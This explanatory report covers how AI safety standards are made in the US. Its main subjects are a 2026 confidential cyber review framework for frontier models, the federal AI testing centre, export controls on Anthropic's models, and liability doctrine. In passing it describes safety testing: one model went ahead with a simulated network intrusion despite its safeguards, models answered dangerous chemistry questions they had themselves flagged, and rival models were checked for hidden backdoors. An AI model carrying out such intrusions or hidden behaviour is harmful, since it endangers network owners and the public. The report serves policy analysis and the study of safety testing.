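# AI safety standards, public participation and the responsibility of developers

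## How safety standards for AI are made and who makes them

A standard is a written set of requirements that a product, test or process should meet. Standards for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) are newer and less settled than those for screw threads, bicycle helmets or web pages. They typically describe how to test a model for dangerous abilities, or how a company should record and manage the risks it finds. A standard is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a court makes it compulsory.

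Governments now want safety standards quickly for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability so far reached. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing these models but did not release the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Developers are the companies that train frontier models and decide whether and how to release them. Can standards that executive agencies set fast, and sometimes leave unpublished, keep developers responsible for safety when academics, nonprofits, smaller developers and the public have little part in writing them? If not, is the closed process to blame, or would the same standards have failed even if they had been written openly?

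### One requirement in five forms

Legislators, officials, engineers and executives could each write a rule that a developer should test a new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks before releasing it, but some versions would be much more binding than others. The wording in this table is made up.

| Form | Who writes it | Example wording | If a developer skips the test |
|---|---|---|---|
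| Statute | A legislature | "No developer shall release a frontier model without first testing it for cyberattack capability." | It breaks the law and faces the penalty in the statute. |
| Regulation | An agency, using power that a statute gives it | "A developer shall complete the test 30 days before release and send the agency the results." | It breaks the law, and the agency can usually act against it. |
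| Agency guidance | An agency, with or without such power | "We recommend this test, and will consider it when we decide whom to investigate." | It breaks no law, but may get less benefit of the doubt. |
| Standard | A standards body, an agency or a group of companies | "The tester shall set the model 40 intrusion tasks on an isolated network and report how many it completes without human help." | Nothing, unless a law, contract or court has made the standard binding. |
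| Company pledge | The developer | "We will test our frontier models for cyberattack capability before we release them." | Its reputation suffers, and customers or regulators may accuse it of deception. |

Of the five texts, only the standard describes what counts as testing. A developer can therefore comply fully with this statute whether it tests its model on forty easy tasks or forty hard ones, so whoever picks the tasks decides much of what the statute requires in practice.

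Regulators often adopt standards through incorporation by reference, in which a regulation names a standard and requires companies to follow it. The text of the standard stays the same, but a company that ignores it now breaks the law.

In the United States no federal regulation requires the cyberattack test. The nearest thing to it is the August framework, which Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes as voluntary. It rests on Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, a presidential instruction to agencies that authorises no compulsory licensing or clearance of new models, as ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) points out. (ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, is the private organisation that coordinates US standards bodies.)

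On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary promise on safety controls. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing", and the administration has not explained how it will monitor them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

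### Who writes standards

Committees write many of the world's technical standards. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies. They send experts, many of them employees of companies with a product at stake, who argue over drafts until the members can vote on a text. According to the National Law Review, ISO, its counterpart for electrical technology (the IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE are already developing AI standards. In the European Union, a company that follows "harmonised" standards is presumed to comply with the matching law.

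Government agencies also write safety standards, and some can enforce them. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, crash-tests cars with dummies, publishes the data and sets national vehicle standards. ABC News contrasts this with AI, where the government has so far relied on companies voluntarily agreeing to share details of their models.

Companies can also write a standard among themselves or with an agency, which tends to be faster because fewer people have to agree. A recent example is DualChem, a chemistry test for AI models. It is the first test to come out of a research agreement between Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, and the government's AI testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts then assembled 600 questions on topics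 such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same answer could help someone make a useful material or a harmful one, and Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. The models were right about half the time, and the best were right about two-thirds of the time. The models also answered most of the questions that they themselves had flagged as potentially dangerous.

Scale keeps the DualChem questions private because models learn tests that circulate widely, and their scores then mean little. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. This division of labour is sensible in principle, but outsiders who cannot see the 600 questions cannot easily judge whether they are the right ones, and they can learn little from a score without knowing what the model had to do.

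### What NIST can and cannot do

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the part of the US Commerce Department that deals with measurement. It produces voluntary guidelines and tools for AI, and supports international technical standards that are "voluntary and market-driven". As the federal coordinator for AI standards, NIST chairs the interagency committee through which agencies align their use of standards, and looks for gaps that standards bodies could fill. Its "Zero Drafts" pilot project aims to speed up the writing of AI standards and involve more people in it.

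NIST is not a regulator, so it cannot order a developer to run a test, fine one that refuses, or stop a release. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has compiled a list of NIST's legal powers. One is to "request" that manufacturers take part in voluntary product standards, and the others generally rely on cooperation too.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to finding and handling the risks of AI systems, is not regulatory, but companies often turn to it for common language because there are no federal AI regulations, according to News From The States. The National Law Review expects NIST's newer work on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to likewise produce guidance that companies treat as standard without any legal duty to do so. A developer's lawyers may well treat such guidance as the safe minimum.

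### The American preference for consensus

Section 12(d) of the U.S. Congress' *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* (1995), which President Clinton signed in March 1996, requires US agencies to use technical standards that voluntary consensus bodies have developed or adopted. Agencies must also consult those bodies, and take part in their work when this serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission and budget. The head of an agency may choose another standard if using a consensus standard would be unlawful or "otherwise impractical", but must send an explanation to the White House budget office, which reports these explanations to Congress each year. The law continued a 1980s policy that the Department of Energy's *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* describes as turning the executive branch from a developer of standards into a customer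 for them.

The detailed instructions are in the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), the budget office's guidance to agencies on using standards. It covers test methods, definitions of terms and management practices as well as specifications for products, and leaves out institutional codes of ethics. It also sets out five attributes that a consensus body's process must have:

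- openness: interested parties can take part on a non-discriminatory basis, under transparent procedures;
- balance: a broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, "with no single interest dominating the decision-making";
- due process: participants get adequate notice, time to review drafts, access to one another's objections and a fair way to resolve conflicts;
- appeals: someone impartial hears complaints about procedure;
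- consensus: participants reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fair consideration of objections.

Two of these are weaker than the budget office first proposed. Its 2014 draft called for opportunities to participate "at all stages" and for "full access" to other participants' views. After commenters complained of the burden, the office dropped the first phrase and cut back the second. It strengthened the requirement for balance, adopting a suggestion that the definition guard against a single dominant interest.

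Some people may not be able to afford to help set standards, even when the process is open to everyone. In its circular on standards, the Office of Management and Budget acknowledges that fees and methods of participation can affect whether small firms, public interest groups and the general public take part, and asks agencies to weigh such barriers when they choose a standard. Standards bodies also often hold copyright in their texts and charge for copies, so a member of the public may have to pay to find out what a regulation based on them requires. The circular encourages free read-only access but does not require it.

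This preference for consensus standards probably doesn't much constrain an agency that wants a standard for frontier AI quickly. The agency may write its own if no suitable consensus standard exists. It may also reject an existing one as "impractical", which the circular defines broadly enough to include a standard that would be ineffective, inefficient or less useful than another. An agency should wait if a consensus body is likely to finish a practical standard in time, but officials who want a test of what the newest models can do to a computer network could plausibly argue that no consensus body will. The circular lists following the five attributes as one of several options for an agency that writes its own standard.

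The preference also does not cover the hardest decision, how much risk is acceptable, which regulators keep the authority to make. The budget office expects methods of measurement to need less scrutiny than standards that rest on less objective factors. In the cyberattack example, a committee of engineers might reasonably settle how to isolate the test network. But deciding how many of the forty tasks a model may complete before it is too dangerous to release means judging how much harm the public should bear, and the circular leaves that judgement to the regulator. It is not obvious who that regulator would be for frontier models in the United States.

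### "Super Intelligence" in federal documents

The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, requires US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that the order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents but not statutes. It defines SI using the existing statutory definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. Stanciuc adds that existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old term.

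The technology and its legal definition have not changed. But AI researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses people in virtually every field, whereas the federal term covers an ordinary spam filter. Usage is also inconsistent. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's topic page on AI, had its new title within a day of the order but still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". California's governor has told state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence".

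### CAISSI

The new vocabulary also appears in the name of the government's AI testing centre, which is part of NIST and has been renamed twice. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It helps NIST write guidelines and industry develop voluntary standards.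 It also assesses rival countries' models, including for hidden backdoors, and works on test methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. The same centre that tests American models for danger is also supposed to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

CAISI has a small budget, which ABC News puts at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a figure of $15 million for 2026, which includes half of a two-year loan. The centre has no permanent director, so the head of NIST is filling in. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

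No statute sets out the centre's duties, and nobody in the federal government or at the frontier AI companies has to act on its findings. A bill in the House of Representatives, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's present role into law and commission a study of whether to move it out of NIST and give it more authority.

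## The 2026 US framework for reviewing frontier models

The executive order behind the federal framework of August 2026 is public, but most of what outsiders know about the framework itself comes from people who heard officials describe it and spoke to reporters anonymously.

### The alarm over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of a new model, Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. The administration had mostly resisted AI safety measures until then. According to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the announcement was a major reason the administration changed its position.

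Whoever gets such a model first has an advantage, because it can find security holes in a bank's systems, for example, whether the user is the bank trying to patch them or a thief trying to get in. Much of what the administration did next makes more sense as an attempt to give defenders a head start than as a general programme of safety testing.

In late April, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for an executive order, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The plans included a working group of technology executives and officials to design the oversight process.

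The government already had a way to test models before release. On 5 May its AI testing centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could measure the models' full capabilities. Transformer reports that later that month the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the new agreements and gave no explanation.

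Trump postponed the order on 21 May. Gizmodo quoted him telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way". The draft had reportedly asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days before release. The version he signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

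### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge. The NSA gathers electronic intelligence, and CISA helps protect civilian networks. The three had 60 days to produce a secret set of tests and a voluntary framework.

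Suppose a developer has nearly finished a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. The process in Section 3 of the order would go roughly like this:

1. The developer asks the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials apply a classified benchmarking process, which measures the model's "advanced cyber capabilities" against a threshold. The director of the NSA decides whether the model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War.
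3. If it is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The government has to accept suitable terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need access to covered models.
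5. The developer releases the model more widely when it likes.

The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no minimum or maximum time between the two releases.

The threshold only determines which models the government reviews. The order sets no second threshold for models too dangerous to release, and it doesn't specify what officials should do if a review goes badly. Section 3 also disclaims any power to license or clear new models. Like most executive orders, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a member of the public could not sue over a review that officials skipped or did badly.

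The tests cover only cyberattacks, not the biological and chemical weapons that CAISI also studies, and the order does not mention CAISI. The agencies in charge must consult the head of NIST when they design the tests and the framework, but the list of those the NSA director consults about a particular model includes neither NIST nor the Commerce Department.

The order requires the agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and gives no other outsiders a role in designing it. It makes the benchmarking classified, though researchers may receive the results "as appropriate". It does not make the framework classified, and it neither requires nor forbids the agencies to publish a draft, invite comments or release the finished version.

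Participation is voluntary, and there is no penalty for staying out. But Arnold & Porter's lawyers note that the order leaves agencies room to create incentives. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden expect that a company that declines may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity help or becoming a trusted partner. These are predictions from lawyers who advise such companies, made before the framework existed.

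### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days after Trump signed the disclaimer of licensing power, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which requires a single company to get a licence for particular exports. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter of 12 June covered the company's Mythos and Fable models and extended to access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic then took the models down.

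Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report based on a copy of the letter (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The department and Anthropic's technical staff began talks within days. In late June the department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

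The order and the letter do not legally contradict each other. The disclaimer applies only to Section 3 of the order, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Commerce acted under export control law, although Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called its use here unprecedented and reported doubts about whether the law reaches people who merely use a model. An 18 June letter from Representative Liccardo's office (2026) raised similar questions. But a developer deciding that summer whether to volunteer a model for review knew that the government had just pushed a competitor's best models off the market, and could reasonably have concluded that cooperating was safer.

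According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through interagency review and did not have to. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon raised concerns about Anthropic's safety with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, though it's unclear how much this influenced the letter.

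In its letter on the partial release, Commerce stated that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). So one department and one company agreed to develop standards together while the company needed the department's permission to sell its main products.

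### The framework of August

The White House met its deadline, with an official confirming on 3 August that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft. On 4 August Semafor, citing people familiar with the plans, reported that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be right if the final text differed considerably from the draft.

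On 4 August, officials went over the framework with companies at the White House. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) cites sources who said that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" attended. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google was also there, and cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

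Several people briefed on the meetings described the contents to reporters, and Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) has the fullest account. None of it has official confirmation:

- A covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- Open models, whose trained weights anyone can download, are outside the framework. One line rules out reading it as a restriction on open models after their release.
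- During the 30 days, models sit in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and employees have limited access.
- Officials from various parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single agency runs it.
- Companies should submit models that are as close as possible to public release.

The exemption for open models is probably the best supported of these, because *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), published in Politico, reported it separately. It is also a large decision to make in private. Anyone can keep and alter a downloaded open model, and its developer cannot recall it if a danger is discovered later. The executive order does not distinguish between open and closed models, so anyone who read only the public text would assume the review covered both.

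The missing definitions are harder to judge because the classified tests may set a precise threshold that the people at a staff-level meeting did not see. If there is no such threshold, officials have wide discretion over which models to request, and a developer cannot tell in advance whether its model qualifies.

It's also unclear whose employees have limited access. Nolan thinks the rule may apply to the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would go further than most earlier proposals, which did little about companies using powerful models internally before release. If it applies to government staff instead, it is an ordinary security precaution.

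Nobody outside the process knows who the trusted partners are or whether they include foreign governments. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that on 12 August, after the deadline, the White House was still working out what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations.

CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. As of early December, no official release or leaked copy seems to have appeared.

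### Why the framework is voluntary and private

The administration has explained the first of these much better than the second. The order's opening section says the government refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and in May Trump tied this to competition with China. A voluntary review with a short window takes companies less time than a licence would, and they can ignore it if it becomes a burden.

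The administration has said little about the secrecy beyond a White House official's remark to Axios that it would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. The remark at least strongly implies that the framework is not classified. Publishing the test questions would help developers and attackers prepare, but that doesn't explain why the public cannot know which kinds of company the framework covers or who may see a model early. Forlini found it unclear whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid input from outside experts or something else.

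The exemption for open models may have a separate reason. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in the same article, offers a simpler explanation, that a scheme for pre-release cooperation was never the right tool for Chinese open models.

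### Who objected

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, published by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asks for the "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details" but accepts that some portions may need to stay confidential. The signatories include groups that rarely agree on regulation, such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left.

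The letter makes three main arguments. First, the government will see the most powerful models before anyone else and could restrict the public's access to them, so the public should know how it uses that position. Second, Congress is writing AI legislation and needs to know what the executive branch already does. Third, a framework shared only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and lead to regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves.

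That last argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far. No AI developer appears to be among the signatories. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source labs worry that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" closed models, but does not name the labs. Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. As Nolan notes, the exemption could also help them, because they face fewer obstacles than the leading companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, blames the secrecy, because the large companies have read the rules and open-source developers mostly have not.

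Other critics disagreed about what was wrong. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to rules that were both secret and voluntary, which suggests that he wanted more regulation. R Street's Adam Thierer saw a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and wanted less regulation. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders would not learn the criteria for an evaluation or the reasons for its outcome. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat and co-sponsor of a bipartisan bill on frontier AI, made a similar point to Nolan's readers from the opposite political side, arguing that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". People with such different aims could all support publication because they all need the text to argue about it.

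### CAISSI's reports and its independence

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, and that CAISI was to continue testing internally. Some officials reportedly thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction and described the president's AI agenda as a "whole-of-government effort".

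The halt was only partial. On 23 July the centre and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers had it attack a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into fully, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. It completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

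This assessment gives readers useful information about an open model that the federal framework would reportedly never cover. The model is also a foreign rival, and the assessment makes American models look good. Detailed reports on the dangers of American models would be more awkward for the administration to publish, but those are the reports that would help the public judge whether American developers are doing enough.

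Legislators of both parties objected to the halt. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June, asking them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement but argued that open findings help outside researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask why the centre had lost two directors, removed documents about its testing agreements and stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The administration had told the centre to study such censorship and propaganda in its own AI plan.

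In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The administration had earlier named the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre, by then called CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News, which carried the story, attributes this to two former government officials who knew of the discussions and asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, and pointed instead to its new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that Trump had commissioned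 from his science advisers.

Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. The centre never had much legal independence, since it belongs to a department whose secretary the president appoints and can dismiss. But its practice of publishing technical results under its own name made it harder to change a finding unnoticed. If the June report is right, the centre lost most of that protection months before the new reporting arrangement.

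### Who took part

The table sets out who is known to have had a part in each decision.

| Step | Who took part | Who had no known part | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early plans for the order, late April | White House officials; executives of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Smaller developers, academics, nonprofits | Press reports |
| Testing agreements, 5 May | CAISI; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI; Anthropic and OpenAI in renegotiation | Smaller developers | Official announcement |
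| Export controls, June | Commerce Department; Anthropic | Other agencies, through any formal review; the models' users | Copies of letters, congressional testimony |
| Design of the framework, June and July | Treasury, NSA, CISA and the offices they consulted; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, on a draft | Open-weight developers, academics, nonprofits, Congress | Executive order for the agencies, press reports for the companies |
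| Briefing on the framework, 4 August | Large developers, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies | Companies without an invitation, nonprofits, the public | Unnamed sources |
| CAISSI's reporting line, autumn | A White House office; CAISSI officials | Congress, the public | Two unnamed former officials |

Some of the gaps may only reflect what reporters found out. An official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three leading labs, and agencies may have consulted academics without announcing it. Even so, if the framework was complete by 1 August, as the White House maintains, the smaller companies that came on 4 August could learn what was in it but had little chance to change it.

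The administration has used a more open process for a related subject. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI, the government's AI testing body, had earlier asked the public for comments on how to deploy AI agents securely. CAISI therefore already knew how to run a consultation when work on the framework began.

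## What it means for a developer to be responsible

The details that officials and reporters have disclosed about the federal framework don't settle who is responsible if a model causes harm after the government has reviewed it. Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" has several meanings. A chief executive who promises that a company takes responsibility for safety could mean that it employs people to prevent accidents, that it will explain any accident that happens, or that it will pay for the damage.

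### Duty, answerability and liability

*Hart on Responsibility* examines four senses of "responsible" that the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart named and illustrated with a story about a drunken sea captain. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew because that was his job (role-responsibility). He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship because he caused it (causal responsibility). Some people thought he was insane, but his doctors considered him responsible for his actions (capacity-responsibility). The courts then held him responsible for the deaths and the lost property, so he faced punishment and had to pay (liability-responsibility).

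The story leaves open who can make the captain explain himself. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, addresses this in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* by defining accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum could be a court, a regulator or a committee of Congress. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* calls the first step, in which the actor gives its reasons, "answerability", and notes that the whole process mostly happens after the event.

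For AI developers, it helps to divide responsibility into three parts:

- duty: who must act to prevent harm;
- answerability: who must explain and justify conduct, and to whom;
- liability: who pays or is punished when harm occurs.

Duty is close to Hart's role-responsibility. Bovens includes consequences in accountability, but in practice answerability and liability often occur separately. A company can settle a lawsuit confidentially, paying without explaining anything, or publish a frank report on an accident without paying anyone.

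Hart's causal sense of responsibility is relevant to liability, because a court usually asks whether the defendant's conduct caused the harm. His capacity sense matters less for companies, but a version of it came up in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and a Canadian tribunal rejected this.

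A developer has central responsibility if it holds all three parts and nobody else's approval removes them. Others can be responsible too, such as a customer who misuses the model or an agency that tests it badly, but the developer can't answer every complaint by pointing to the government's review. It makes sense to give the developer this responsibility because it knows the most about the model, decides when to release it and earns the money from it. Trump's call for "self-policing" at the signing of the Accord gives developers a duty of sorts, but leaves open who they have to answer to and who pays if they fail.

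### How a standard enters a US court

People who sue over an injury in the United States mostly rely on state tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the injury. Standards are useful evidence of what reasonable care involves. An expert witness might testify that developers normally give a model forty intrusion tasks on an isolated network before release, and that the defendant gave its model none. The standard wouldn't bind the defendant, but a jury could find it persuasive. A developer that had run all forty tasks could use the same standard in its defence.

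The law firm Ropes & Gray expects something like this to happen with the federal framework, because voluntary arrangements that most of an industry joins tend to become the standard of care. The prediction is reasonable for voluntary frameworks in general, but this one is unpublished and its tests are classified. An expert can't easily tell a jury what the framework requires if neither side can produce the text.

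A company that follows industry custom can still be held liable. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed forecasts that had led other tugs to take shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York held the two tugs' owners liable, reasoning that an entire industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting new and available devices.

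Six AI companies that all run the same weak test therefore can't rely on each other's example to prove that the test was good enough. But someone suing a developer would have to show that a better precaution was available. Radio receivers were cheap and already on sale in 1928, but availability is harder to show for AI precautions if most of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the developers or under government secrecy.

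Courts give regulations more weight than custom, but showing that a company followed them, known as the compliance defence, usually doesn't settle the case. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of state law that judges often follow, treats compliance as evidence of reasonable care but still allows a finding of negligence. This makes sense if regulations are minimums and companies sometimes know about dangers that the regulator never considered. Breaking a safety law affects a case much more, because in most states violating a statute without an excuse is negligence in itself if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of accident.

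Some states are more generous to companies. Section 768.1256 of the Florida Statutes presumes that a product is not defective if it complied with the relevant government standards, although the plaintiff can rebut this. The presumption applies only if the standards were designed to prevent the type of harm that occurred and the company had to comply with them to sell the product. The federal framework is voluntary, so it would almost certainly fail the second condition.

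### When federal law blocks the claim

Preemption is a much stronger defence than compliance. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so a state tort claim that conflicts with federal law fails, however careless the company was. Congress can write preemption into a statute, or a court can infer it from a conflict between federal and state law. The Supreme Court has found preemption in some cases and rejected it in others.

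Alexis Geier hit a tree in Washington, DC, while driving a 1987 Honda Accord. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no airbag, and she argued that this made its design defective. The federal standard for that year required airbags or other automatic restraints in only some of a manufacturer's cars. The Transportation Department had chosen to phase in a mixture of devices, partly so that the public would accept them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a state-law duty to install airbags would obstruct this plan, so the federal standard barred her claim. The Court reached this result even though the statute had a clause preserving common-law liability for companies that complied with federal standards.

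In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a federal decision not to regulate did not protect a manufacturer from a lawsuit. Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat in 1995, and the propeller struck and killed her. Her husband sued the maker of the engine for selling it without a propeller guard. The company argued that it was protected because the Coast Guard had considered requiring guards and declined in 1990. The Court rejected this argument because the Coast Guard, though it had not found a guard that would work on every boat, had never decided that boats should be free of guards or that states should not act on the matter.

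An agency's approval of a particular product can give its maker more protection from lawsuits. In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure stated on its label. Riegel survived and sued the maker over the catheter's design and labelling. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter before it went on sale, through a type of review that took an average of 1,200 hours. Federal law bars states from imposing requirements on medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that duties under state tort law count as such requirements, so the approval blocked his claims. Patients can still sue over a breach of the federal requirements.

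Justice Scalia's opinion in *Riegel* gives a fair argument for this result. A jury sees the person a device injured but not the patients it helped, so the jury may demand a level of safety that keeps useful devices off the market. But this argument depends heavily on the quality of the review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a pacemaker that reached the market by a quicker route. The FDA spent about 20 hours on each such application, mainly checking whether the device was equivalent to an older one.

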